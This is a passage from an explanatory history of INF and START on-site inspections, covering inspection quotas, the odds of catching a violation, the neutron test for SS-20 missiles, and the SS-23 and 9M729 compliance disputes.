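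If the escort's answers did not resolve a question, the inspectors could ask for a photograph. The host could first take test photographs and keep them. The escort then used the inspectors' camera to take two photographs, one for each government, with a measuring rod in the picture for scale. The camera made Polaroid prints, so both sides could see on the spot what the inspectors were taking home.

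The photograph, the question and any explanation then went into the inspection report. The team had to give the escort a draft in English and Russian within two hours of the inspection's end, and both sides had to complete and sign the report within four. It recorded the type of inspection, the site, the number of treaty items the team saw, and any measurements. The host could add comments, but Richter notes that neither the inspectors nor the escorts could add a verdict on compliance.

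Officials in Washington or Moscow then decided whether an ambiguity deserved more attention. They could take it to the Special Verification Commission if it did; otherwise it remained a note in the report.

This procedure kept minor misunderstandings from becoming diplomatic incidents and made it hard for either side to dispute later what the inspectors had seen. It was less suited to handling a serious violation. The inspectors had to return promptly to the point of entry and leave the country within 24 hours, and the procedure did not let them seize a suspicious object or stay to guard it. If officials at home wanted a second look, they had to announce another visit and use another inspection from the quota, and the host could have moved the object by then.

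### Quotas, totals and the number of sites

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five:

(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 185

Each "year" began on 1 June, the date the treaty entered into force in 1988. Short-notice inspections could not begin until 90 days after entry into force, so the parties had only nine months to use the first 20.

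Harahan reports that each side carried out all 60 of the short-notice inspections it was entitled to in the first three years. Each side could inspect only one active site and one former site at a time under this quota, which limited how quickly it could use its inspections. A short-notice team also had to go home after a single inspection, whereas a baseline team could travel on to another site. No more than half of a year's quota could be used in any one country that hosted the other side's missiles.

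The treaty's inspection totals are much larger. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 American inspections over the 13 years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. Much of the difference comes from the Soviet Union's longer list of sites, which required more baseline and close-out inspections.

Only a minority of these inspections can have been short-notice visits, even if both sides used their full quotas to the end. The totals are also hard to break down. Richter reports more than 400 American and 230 Soviet inspections by the end of May 1991. By then the parties had destroyed their missiles, only a few dozen close-out inspections remained, and each side had 125 short-notice visits left. These remaining inspections are too few to account for the later totals, so the State Department probably included portal monitoring in some form, perhaps by counting each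 new group of inspectors at the factory gates.

Sources also disagree about whether there were 130 or 133 Soviet sites. Richter attributes the difference to how the two governments counted. The data memorandum of November 1987 listed 133 Soviet bases and facilities, but some shared a location. An update in July 1988 reduced the list to 130. Richter's figures for American sites also fall, from 34 to 31.

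In 2001 the State Department was still using the older Soviet figure of 133 alongside the later American figure of 31, so its comparison appears to mix two ways of counting. Harahan's history gives 130 sites, but its yearly figures for American close-out inspections add up to 133. The figure of 130 is better for estimating how much of the list a team could cover, because it is closer to the number of separate places inspectors had to visit.

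### What the visits found

Little has been published about what short-notice inspectors found. The protocol required them to get their government's permission before disclosing what they had learned, and the official accounts are summaries. Harahan's account of short-notice inspections in the first three years does not mention any in which inspectors found a banned missile.

It also reports that no team extended an inspection beyond 24 hours during that period. This is weak evidence that teams rarely left with urgent questions unanswered, because an extension needed the escort's consent and a host with something to hide could have refused.

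Lajoie, the director of the American inspection agency, was more positive at the end of 1988. After helping to inspect a Soviet cruise missile site in Latvia, he told a local newspaper that the treaty "is being fulfilled irreproachably". He based this on about 150 inspections, most of which cannot have been short-notice visits. He was also speaking to the Soviet press as a guest, and two and a half years of missile destruction remained. But the baseline inspections support his view, since Richter concludes that they generally confirmed the data the two sides had exchanged.

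Inspectors also learned something about the other side's forces, even when they found no violation. In March 1989, after inspecting the SS-20 base at Kansk, in Siberia, an American team posed for a photograph with its escorts in front of a large map of the Soviet unit's "Battle Path". Harahan lists short-notice visits among the inspections that American inspectors found most interesting, especially those to former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25. Until START entered into force, these visits gave Americans a right to enter bases for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty did not limit.

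After May 1991, no declared INF missiles remained to count, so inspectors instead visited former sites to confirm that no one had resumed banned activity there. The visits made it harder to reuse places that already had suitable roads, garages and trained staff, although a cheating government had good reason to avoid those sites anyway. The remaining quota allowed American inspectors only 125 visits over ten years, less than one for each Soviet site.

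### The odds of catching a violation

A simple sampling calculation gives some idea of how much a clean record should reassure anyone. Suppose that 5 of the 130 Soviet sites are hiding a violation, and that American inspectors choose 20 different sites at random in a year. They leave 110 sites unvisited. The chance that the first of the five violating sites is among those 110 is 110/130. If it is, the chance that the second is also among them is 109/129, and so on. The inspectors therefore miss all five with a probability of

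(110/130) × (109/129) × (108/128) × (107/127) × (106/126) ≈ 0.43

They have about a 57 percent chance of reaching at least one. The next table gives the same probability for the later quotas and for a case with only one site in violation.

| Different sites visited | Chance of reaching at least one of 5 violating sites | Chance of reaching a single violating site |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one year at the first quota) | 57% | 15% |
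| 15 (one year at the second quota) | 46% | 12% |
| 10 (one year at the last quota) | 33% | 8% |
| 60 (three years at the first quota) | 96% | 46% |

A three-year violation at several sites would have been risky, but one at a single site had a better than even chance of escaping random visits. A cheating government would therefore have had some reason to put its hidden missiles in one place. The two sides had equal quotas, but Soviet inspectors could cover a much larger share of sites because there were only 31 on the American side. Twenty Soviet visits in a year would have had about a 65 percent chance of reaching a single site in violation.

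The calculation treats all 130 sites as open to short-notice inspection, although the treaty exempted missile production plants and active elimination sites. It also assumes that inspectors choose sites at random. Using satellite images to select them would improve the inspectors' chances of finding a violation if the images were informative, but the inspected side could respond by hiding the violation at a site that looked ordinary.

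But the most important assumption is that the violation is visible on the day of the inspection. If inspectors at a violating site have only an even chance of seeing it, the 57 percent falls to about 33 percent.

Inspectors may well not always have seen a violation, because the host could hide missiles without knowing which site they would choose. As soon as it received the announcement, it could have told all five violating sites to move their illegal missiles elsewhere. It had at least 20 hours to do this before the inspectors named the site, and no movement restrictions applied anywhere during that time. The extra hour after the naming was a minor loophole by comparison.

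Clearing the sites would also have been risky. An SS-20 launcher was almost 17 metres long and weighed 40 tonnes without its missile. The host would have had to move several of them every time the Americans announced a visit, up to 20 times a year, using crews who knew what they were doing and why. A satellite might have photographed a launcher on the road, and the host would have had to explain it. Short-notice inspections probably deterred cheating at declared sites more by forcing a cheater to make these movements than by the chance that ten inspectors would find a hidden missile.

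## The neutron test for SS-20 missiles at converted INF bases

Measuring and weighing were of little help at bases where the Soviet Union had replaced its SS-20s with SS-25s. The INF Treaty permitted the SS-25 because of its 10,500-kilometre range, but like the SS-20, it travelled on a road launcher inside a sealed canister. American negotiators worried that some of these canisters might hold SS-20s, according to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of Harahan's official history. A converted base would have been a convenient place to keep them because it already had launchers and missile crews.

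Inspectors could weigh or look inside other large containers, but if the host declared that a canister held an SS-25, they could examine it only from the outside. The Americans therefore needed a difference between the SS-25 and the SS-20 that they could detect through a closed canister. They chose the number of warheads, since the SS-25 carried one and the SS-20 carried three.

After much discussion, Moscow agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming from the canister. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a 1989 presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes this as the treaty's only verification provision dealing with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

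### Why neutrons distinguish one warhead from three

Plutonium constantly emits fast neutrons because some of its atoms, mainly those of the isotope plutonium-240, split spontaneously. These neutrons can split other atoms, which release more. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint American and Soviet study, estimates the output of a hypothetical warhead containing four kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. Each kilogram produces about 56,000 neutrons a second. Further splitting inside the warhead nearly doubles the total, so about 400,000 neutrons a second leave its surface.

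The neutrons spread out in all directions, so their intensity falls with the square of the distance. If nothing absorbs them, the intensity two metres from the warhead is

400,000 / (4π × 2²) ≈ 8,000 neutrons per square metre per second

The natural background at sea level is about 50, so a detector beside the canister should have no trouble picking up the warhead.

Three similar warheads emit about three times as many neutrons as one. They also sit at different points in the missile's nose, so a map of the readings should have a different shape. The overall level probably mattered more than the shape, because from a metre or two away three closely packed warheads look much like one stronger source.

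Sandia designed the American detector in the late 1980s, according to Sandia Lab News. START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission later approved an equipment list that describes a Sandia detector filled with helium-3 and surrounded by polyethylene. The list gives a counting time of about 150 seconds. The polyethylene, a plastic rich in hydrogen, slows the fast neutrons. The helium-3 then captures them, and each capture produces an electrical pulse that the instrument counts.

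### The benchmark readings of 1989

The treaty's inspection protocol allowed "radiation detection devices" but did not explain how inspectors should use them. It gave the two governments 30 days after entry into force to agree on the equipment and methods. They signed the final procedure on 21 December 1989, almost 18 months after that deadline. Marlow (1991), in *Neutron detection as a tool to monitor the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty*, uses the development of a working test from the protocol's vague wording as an example of what laboratory scientists can contribute to a treaty.

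The test depended on knowing what neutron readings a normal SS-25 produced. In the summer of 1989, Commander Williams, whose team had measured the Soviet missiles the year before, led a special team to two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and the other with SS-25s. Their readings became the standard for later inspections.

The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed that December, sets out how to take these benchmark readings:

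1. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two SS-20s and two SS-25s.
2. The Soviet side took readings on a horizontal grid no more than half a metre below each canister, centred near the point of strongest radiation. The grid was four metres square, with points every half metre, and 57 of its points were accessible under both missiles. There were nine more points along the top of the canister and seven on a vertical line beside it.
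3. They took two readings at each point. If the higher was more than 30 percent above the lower, they took a third. The benchmark for each point was the average for the two missiles of that type.
4. The Americans then chose one measured canister of each type for the Soviet side to open, so that they could see that it held the right missile.

The exercise required at least 584 readings, two at each of 73 points on each of four missiles. Opening the canisters afterwards was an important safeguard, because the Soviet Union would have risked immediate exposure if it had put an SS-20 in a supposed SS-25 canister to distort the benchmark.

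Williams's team may not have followed this procedure exactly. In the December text, the benchmark readings are still to come and the Soviet hosts are to do the measuring, whereas Harahan describes the American team taking the readings in the summer and Soviet escorts confirming them. The two sides were using provisional rules at the time, which may explain the difference.

### The test at a converted base

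The Soviet Union also needed to be sure that the American detector only counted neutrons. Under the 1989 agreement, the Americans had to bring three detectors, and the Soviet side chose one to buy and study for 30 days. The Americans couldn't know which one it would choose, so hiding a spying device in any of them would have been a considerable risk. Soviet officials could also partly dismantle the other two in front of the Americans.

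Approved detectors stayed at the point of entry, in the inspectors' sealed containers, inside a store that neither side could open alone. When a team arrived, it had up to four hours to check the seals and make sure a detector still worked. This check may have made the inspection less of a surprise, because if inspectors did it only when they intended to visit an SS-25 base, the host could have guessed what kind of site they were about to name.

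At the base, the team calibrated the detector with a standard neutron source. It then chose up to ten points on the grid below each canister, and could have readings taken at up to four more along the top. As with the benchmark, there were two readings at each point, and a third if the first two differed too much. At 150 seconds a reading, two readings at each of 14 points would take 70 minutes per canister. With one detector, nine canisters would take ten and a half hours of a 24-hour inspection, although the agreed equipment included two detectors.

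The team compared each result with the SS-25 benchmark for the same point. The missile passed if every result was within 50 percent of its benchmark. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister and let the inspectors see that the missile inside was not an SS-20.

The numbers in this example are invented. They are neutron counts per second at three of the possible points.

| Point below the canister | SS-25 benchmark | Accepted range | Canister A | Canister B | Canister C |
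|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the centre line | 40 | 20 to 60 | 46 | 120 | 1 |
| 1 metre to the side | 28 | 14 to 42 | 25 | 84 | 1 |
| 2 metres to the side | 14 | 7 to 21 | 19 | 42 | 1 |
| Result | | | Passes | Host must open | Host must open |

Canister A's centre-line result of 46 is the average of two readings, 44 and 48, which differ by about 9 percent, so no third reading is needed. The result is 15 percent above the benchmark, and the other two results are also within range. If the outermost result had been 22 instead of 19, it would have been 57 percent above its benchmark, and the host would have had to open the canister even though the other results were normal.

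Canister B gives three times the benchmark reading everywhere, as three warheads of equal strength would. Canister C gives almost no reading. It could hold an SS-20 without its warheads, or an SS-25 whose warhead has been removed for maintenance, and the host can settle the question by opening the canister.

The rule did not involve comparing a canister with the SS-20 benchmark readings, which had served only to show that the detector could tell the two missiles apart. The test could therefore continue once the SS-20s were gone. The Soviet Union destroyed the last declared one on 11 May 1991, according to a history later added to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987).

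Even if every canister passed, the inspectors could choose one for the host to open. Until the two governments agreed on a different method, the host had to remove the front cover and open portholes in the canister's front section. The team chose after it had finished measuring, so it could pick the canister with the oddest readings, although Harahan calls the selection random.

If one canister in nine held an SS-20 and its readings looked normal, a random choice would find it 11 percent of the time. The chance of finding it at least once in six such inspections would be

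1 − (8/9)⁶ ≈ 51 percent

### What the readings revealed about warheads

Both governments worried that a detector might reveal how their warheads worked. The Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1993) says they therefore chose an instrument that counted neutrons without measuring their energy. They considered no detector of gamma rays, the high-energy light that warheads also emit, acceptable. Engineers had ideas for disguising the sensitive part of gamma-ray data, but these met with scepticism because the other side might secretly recover the hidden information.

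*Detecting Nuclear Warheads* shows why gamma rays were more sensitive. Fetter and colleagues compared two model plutonium warheads that differed only in the heavy layer around the core, which was tungsten in one and depleted uranium in the other. Both emitted about 400,000 neutrons a second, so a neutron counter could not have told them apart. Their strongest gamma rays had different energies, however, and a good detector could have identified the uranium.

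The neutron readings revealed roughly where in the missile the warhead sat and how strongly it emitted neutrons. An analyst could use this to estimate the amount of plutonium. But Fetter and colleagues argued that any plutonium warhead of the size they assumed must contain roughly four kilograms of plutonium, so the estimate would probably have added little to what American weapon designers already knew.

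The two governments took similar care with the X-ray machine planned for the factory gate at Votkinsk. The Americans could use it only on the second stage of an SS-25, well away from the warhead, and the Soviets could shield the rest of the missile. If an image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it and start again.

The Soviet Union had the right to use its own neutron detector, and the 1989 agreement lists one, the SRPS-2, but the two sides still had to agree on how to use it. Soviet inspectors had less need for a detector, because the United States had no mobile ICBMs in service that could have hidden a banned missile in the same way.

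### Shielding and other ways to cheat

Fetter and colleagues concluded that a cheater could probably evade any detector that relied only on a warhead's own radiation. Neutrons pass easily through most metals, but bulky materials rich in hydrogen, such as polyethylene, slow and absorb them. Fetter and colleagues thought a few centimetres of a suitable absorber could reduce a warhead's neutron output up to about tenfold.

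To hide three warheads with shielding, the host would have had to reduce the neutron readings to about those of one warhead. Too much shielding would have failed the INF test, because unusually low readings also obliged the host to open the canister. In the invented example, a shield that absorbs 60 percent of the neutrons from canister B lowers its readings from 120, 84 and 42 to 48, 34 and 17, and the canister passes. A shield that absorbs 90 percent lowers them to 12, 8 and 4, and the canister fails.

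With three equal warheads, any shield that evenly absorbed between 50 and 83 percent of the neutrons would have worked. The real task would have been harder, because the warheads of the two missiles may have differed in strength and position, and the shielded missile had to match the benchmark at whichever points the inspectors chose. But Soviet engineers could have practised until they got it right, because the Soviet Union owned an American detector, a signed copy of the benchmark readings and plenty of SS-25s to compare with.

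A cheater might not have needed a shield. The test counted warheads and did not identify the missile underneath them, so an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed. Warheads that used uranium instead of plutonium could also have complicated the test. One such warhead modelled by Fetter and colleagues emitted only 30 neutrons a second. Moss, Byrd and colleagues warn in *Detection of Uranium-Based Nuclear Weapons Using Neutron-Induced Fission* that a cheater can often shield all-uranium weapons easily, and that inspectors may have to fire neutrons at a suspect object to find them. An SS-20 with only uranium warheads would have failed the INF test because its readings were too low, but one with a single plutonium warhead and two uranium ones might have passed.

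High-energy X-rays could have exposed both extra warheads and heavy shielding, but inspectors had no right to use them at converted bases. To guard against a well-disguised SS-20, they could have opened the canister after the measurements.

A simpler way to cheat was to drive the missile away. The movement restrictions before an inspection did not cover SS-25 launchers, so one could lawfully leave the base while the inspectors were travelling. A satellite might have photographed the launcher on the road, but the picture would have shown what looked like a legal SS-25.

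### Results in use

Harahan reports that inspectors used the detectors mainly on short-notice visits, but he does not say how many canisters they measured or how many failed the 50 percent rule. He also does not mention any SS-20 found in an SS-25 canister. An occasional high reading that the host resolved by opening the canister could easily have gone unreported.

There is better evidence that the equipment worked and that both sides found it acceptable. The two governments later approved the same Sandia equipment for START and New START, where inspectors used it to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

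## The SS-23 and 9M729 missiles, which INF site inspections did not reveal

Inspectors could use their tape measures, scales and neutron detectors only at sites that the INF Treaty opened to them. The two most serious compliance disputes concerned missiles that inspectors never had a chance to examine. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union transferred SS-23 ballistic missiles to three of its allies, and the United States did not learn of the transfers until 1990. Russia began flight-testing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, in 2008, seven years after the right to inspect had expired.

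### How the SS-23s came to light

The SS-23 was a mobile missile in the treaty's "shorter-range" class, which covered ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared 239 of them and, according to Richter, destroyed the last one on 25 July 1989.

Around the beginning of March 1990, a German newspaper reported that East Germany still had SS-23 missiles. American satellites then spotted a launcher and a transporter there but no missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990). On 7 March the East German government, by then led by reform-minded communists, admitted having 24 SS-23s with conventional warheads, and four launchers. It said it had begun destroying the equipment in February.

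Washington asked Moscow's other allies whether they had SS-23s. Czechoslovakia reported 72 missiles and gave their size and weight but not their name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990). In September Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, told Congress that the latest count for all of Eastern Europe was below 50. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) gives the figure that has lasted, a total of 72 missiles, with 24 each transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria two years before the treaty was signed. Czechoslovakia's earlier number may have been a garbled version of this total. If 72 is right, the Soviet declaration left out nearly a quarter of the 311 SS-23s now known to have existed.

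### The argument over legality

Moscow replied that it had sold or given the missiles to East Germany before December 1987, so it had no duty to destroy or report them. American officials thought this was probably true, and the treaty's wording supported the Soviet position. Each party had to eliminate "its" missiles, and the three allies were not parties. A transfer after signature would have been illegal, because a party had to destroy every such missile it owned and could not build more. Legality therefore depended on the date of the transfer. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, doubted that American intelligence could establish that date, since it had not even suspected the missiles were there.

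The American judgment grew harsher over the next 18 months. On the day of the East German admission, Ronald Lehman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate committee that he could not call the missiles illegal, only covert. The president's next report on Soviet violations covered the affair, according to *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (Bush, 1991). In September 1991 Lehman's agency concluded that the Soviet Union had run "an undisclosed program of cooperation" with its allies and had negotiated in bad faith.

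The agency also found a probable violation limited to re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere. It thought the Soviet Union had probably failed to destroy re-entry vehicles from the cooperation programmes in the way the treaty required. David Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reprints both findings in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005).

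The charge of bad faith is easier to defend. During the negotiations, Moscow had insisted that West Germany give up its American-made Pershing 1a missiles, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised to destroy them. The Soviet Union had a similar arrangement with its allies but did not disclose it. Hyde also pointed out that Moscow had raised its declared total from 200 to 239 before the treaty entered into force. He argued that Soviet officials must have decided then to leave out the missiles in Eastern Europe, but some American officials suspected that Moscow had lost track of them.

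But according to the Senate committee, the American negotiators had also left a gap by never asking about missiles that the Soviet Union shared with allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershings.

### Why inspectors missed the SS-23s

American inspectors were working in East Germany and Czechoslovakia while the SS-23s were there. The treaty listed six Soviet missile bases in East Germany and one in Czechoslovakia, but the hidden SS-23s belonged to the allied armies, whose bases were not listed. Bulgaria had no listed sites. The missiles came to light when the Americans had their largest yearly quota of short-notice inspections, so timing does not explain why the inspections missed them.

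In July 1988 inspectors visited the factory in Petropavlovsk, Kazakhstan, that had made SS-23s, but only to check that production had stopped. They confirmed that it had. An audited count of the factory's total output might have exposed the missing missiles.

The challenge inspections that the United States was proposing by June 1987 would not have revealed the SS-23s either, because the proposal did not cover the bases of Soviet allies. Even unlimited access to Soviet territory would not have revealed the missiles, because they were outside it.

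The inspectors would have needed the consent of East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Richter recounts that Moscow wanted a treaty with more parties, to bind West Germany, while Washington insisted on a bilateral one. A wider treaty would probably have banned the East European missiles too, but their owners might not have declared them.

Inspectors would also have needed some idea of where to look. Hyde thought the affair showed how little American intelligence knew about Soviet production and deployment of the missile. In 1988 the Pentagon had publicly put the number of SS-23s at "over 75", about a third of what Moscow declared. The fall of the old East German government, rather than an inspection, exposed the missiles. Hyde concluded that on-site inspection could make up for only a small part of what satellites missed.

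Destroying the missiles took another 12 years. Germany destroyed the last East German one in November 1991, and the Czech Republic finished in 1996. In 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia were still refusing to destroy theirs, citing cost, the environment and national security. Slovakia relented in October 2000, after the United States had paid about $300,000 for the work, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Slovakia Destroys SS-23 Missiles* (2000). Bulgaria followed in 2002. INF inspectors had no role in verifying the destruction.

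### The American case against the 9M729

The SS-23 was an old missile held by countries that should not have had it, while Russia developed the 9M729 after the inspections had ended. The dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, Ford's State Department history of such disputes, *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), and Ryan's *After the INF Treaty* (2017).

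| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2001 | The right to inspect expires |
| October 2003 | The treaty commission holds its last meeting for 13 years |
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to tell members of Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the missile with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
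| November 2016 | The treaty commission meets again and makes no progress |
| December 2016 | Russia moves one unit from the test site to another base |
| Late 2017 | The United States publishes the missile's Russian name, and Russia admits that it exists |
| January 2019 | Russia displays the missile's canister |
| August 2019 | The United States withdraws from the treaty |

The most detailed public explanation of the violation is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement given to the press in November 2018. Under an exception in the treaty, the parties could test missiles for ships and aircraft from the ground if they used a fixed launcher built only for testing. According to Coats, Russia exploited this exception by first firing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then firing the same missile from a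 mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres.

Each series of tests looked lawful by itself, since the first could have involved a naval missile and the second a short-range army one. Together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range. Under the treaty, if one missile of a type fell within the ban, all missiles of that type did. The American case therefore depended on showing that both series used the same missile. This was harder to show because the missile's designer, the Novator bureau, was developing other cruise missiles that closely resembled it. Coats thought Russia had counted on these permitted missiles to hide the violation.

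The United States has never explained publicly how it detected the violation. It gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher vehicle. State Department officials told Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, that they withheld the evidence from the public to protect sources and methods. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the Americans knew. This secrecy is understandable, but it left outsiders to take the central claim about range on trust.

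### Russia's denial and the display of January 2019

Russia denied any violation throughout. After acknowledging the missile, it said the 9M729 was an upgrade of a missile in its short-range Iskander system. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia had tested the 9M729 to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. Coats replied that Russia had still not answered questions about the earlier flights from the fixed launcher.

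Russia also accused the United States of cheating, mainly over the Mk-41 launcher at an American missile defence base in Romania. Warships use a version of this launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, whose range would make them illegal on land. Washington said the launchers in Romania could not fire Tomahawks without changes, including new software. Ryan concluded that Russia had definitely broken the treaty if press reports about its missile were accurate, but that the United States had come very close to doing so.

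At a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly to a banned range. In return, the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

Eight days later Russia showed the 9M729's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. Russian officials said the missile was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. US and other NATO officials did not attend and called the event a publicity exercise.

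They also had a technical objection. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly in its standard mode before running out of fuel. That distance depends on the missile's fuel, weight, altitude and flight path, none of which is visible from outside a canister. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that inspecting the missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel". Inspectors would have faced a similar difficulty in the dispute over Romania, because they could have looked at the launcher without learning what its software allowed.

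### Whether inspectors could have caught the 9M729

The simplest explanation for why inspections did not reveal the 9M729 is that they had already ended. The United States had no right to inspect sites in Russia under the INF Treaty after May 2001, and Coats dates the start of the missile's development to the mid-2000s.

Longer inspection rights might not have exposed the 9M729. Russia tested the missile at Kapustin Yar, a range near the Caspian Sea where Americans had watched the Soviet Union destroy SS-20s. As a former elimination site, the range would probably have remained open to short-notice visits if those had continued. But an inspector who arrived on the day of a test would have seen a missile on either a fixed test launcher or a mobile launcher, and Russia had a lawful explanation for both.

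Repeated visits might still have helped. By measuring missiles at both launchers, inspectors could have strengthened or weakened the American claim that the missiles were the same type. Russia could have answered that similar dimensions did not make two missiles identical, which would have been hard to disprove because several similar-looking missiles were in development.

A right to visit undeclared sites would have been more useful after Russia moved 9M729 missiles away from the test range in late 2016. Inspectors who found them at an operational base could have forced Russia to acknowledge the missile perhaps a year sooner. They would still have needed flight data to prove its range, unless the treaty had also let them open the missile and measure its fuel tank. INF inspectors were never allowed to do that, even with the missiles the treaty listed. Russia could also have driven the launchers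 away before the inspectors arrived.

Intelligence showed where the 9M729 had flown, how far, and from what kind of launcher, years before Russia deployed it. Inspectors could not have supplied this information. The political response was much slower. Christopher Ford, then the State Department official in charge of arms control, notes that the department's annual reports from 2010 to 2013 recorded no new INF problems, although the tests had begun in 2008. Richter adds that after 2001 the two sides had no cooperative source of data for resolving ambiguities. Continued inspections would at least have kept officials from both countries meeting regularly over the treaty.

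### What inspectors were there to do

Defenders of the INF inspections can argue that neither case was a failure of inspection, because inspectors had no mandate to search whole countries. Their job was to check the declarations and make cheating riskier at places that already had missile crews, garages and launch equipment. By that measure they did well. The Soviet Union destroyed all 1,846 missiles it had declared, and Washington never accused it of keeping a secret force at a declared base.

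The problems that arose at known sites were minor. A 1993 report to Congress, which Hafemeister reprints in part, lists six violations besides the SS-23 affair. In one, two SS-12 missiles were still at the Saryozek base when they should have been gone. In another, crews had briefly parked SS-20s just outside the boundaries of two elimination sites. The Soviet Union corrected its practices, or the two sides agreed on new procedures. Hafemeister judged none of the six militarily significant and blamed them mostly on Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over complicated rules.

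This is a fair account of the inspectors' purpose, but it does not show that they deterred cheating elsewhere. Moscow had moved the SS-23s to its allies before inspections began. Russia disguised the 9M729's tests after inspections had ended, so it was presumably trying to deceive American satellites and other sensors.

The reply also leaves open whether verification as a whole was good enough. Paul Nitze's standard was that it should catch militarily significant violations in time. Secretary of State James Baker added in 1992 that the United States should also detect patterns of smaller violations. Verification failed Baker's test in the case of the undeclared SS-23s, because the United States learned of them mainly by political luck. Whether verification also failed Nitze's test is harder to say. Seventy-two missiles were few compared with the Soviet arsenal, but they would have mattered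 more with nuclear warheads, and Hyde noted that some people had begun to doubt the claim that they were purely conventional.

The 9M729 case comes closer than the SS-23 case to meeting the standard of detecting a violation in time to respond effectively. The United States knew about the missile before Russia deployed it, and Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that it would not give Russia a significant military advantage. The United States had time to respond but found no response that changed Russian policy.

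### The end of the treaty

By then Russia had been unhappy with the treaty for more than a decade. Soon after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russian leaders began to suggest leaving the INF Treaty. In October 2017 Vladimir Putin raised a grievance that better inspections would not have removed. He called the treaty a form of unilateral disarmament, because in 1987 the United States had medium-range missiles at sea and in the air and the Soviet Union did not.

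Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He cited the Russian violation and also China, which was free to build the missiles the treaty banned because it had never joined. In December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. The American withdrawal took effect six months later.

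Russia then said it would not deploy medium-range missiles on land unless the United States did. This promise meant little to Washington, which believed Russia had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729. On 4 August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia.

That October, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine more than 20 times since August, and that one of the missiles had flown over 1,200 kilometres. If the officials identified the missile correctly, it can fly more than twice as far as Russia had claimed.

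## START short-notice inspections of declared bases

START inspectors followed much the same timetable as INF inspectors, including the nine-hour limit for reaching a site. But START allowed many missiles, so an inspector who found an SS-25 had to determine whether it was one of those declared at that base, and perhaps whether it carried more than its one permitted warhead.

START gave inspectors new ways to check declared bases. They could examine the front end of a missile to check its warheads, which INF inspectors never did. They could also read the serial numbers on mobile ICBMs and use a satellite receiver to confirm that they were at the silo they had asked for.

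A short-notice team could also visit more than one site on a trip, whereas an INF team had to go home after one. Under the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the team named the next site within 12 hours of completing its paperwork at the first, or returned to the point of entry and named it there. According to FAS, these rules gave the second site as much warning as it would have had if the inspectors had arrived from abroad. The host could reject a proposed inspector only for a criminal indictment on its territory, a conviction or an earlier expulsion.

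### How often inspectors could come

Each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year under three quotas.

| Inspection | Yearly quota for each side | Limit at one place |
|---|---|---|
| Data update and suspect-site, combined | 15 | 2 a year |
| Re-entry vehicle | 10 | 2 a year |
| Formerly declared facility | 3 | 2 a year |

A separate rule covered exercises in which mobile missiles left their bases. When the missiles returned, the other side could inspect up to 40 percent of the bases involved to check that the right launchers had come back.

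In 1995 the former Soviet Union had 65 sites open to inspection and the United States had 36, according to Brigadier General Gregory Govan, then head of the On-Site Inspection Agency, in *DoD News Briefing* (Govan, 1995). If each side used all 15 of its yearly data update inspections at different sites, American inspectors could reach 23 percent of the former Soviet sites, and inspectors from the former Soviet states could reach 42 percent of the American ones.

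The limit of two data update inspections a year spared bases from constant disruption, but it also meant that after the second, commanders could expect no more until the next year. A team might still come to inspect warheads.

### Counting missiles at a base

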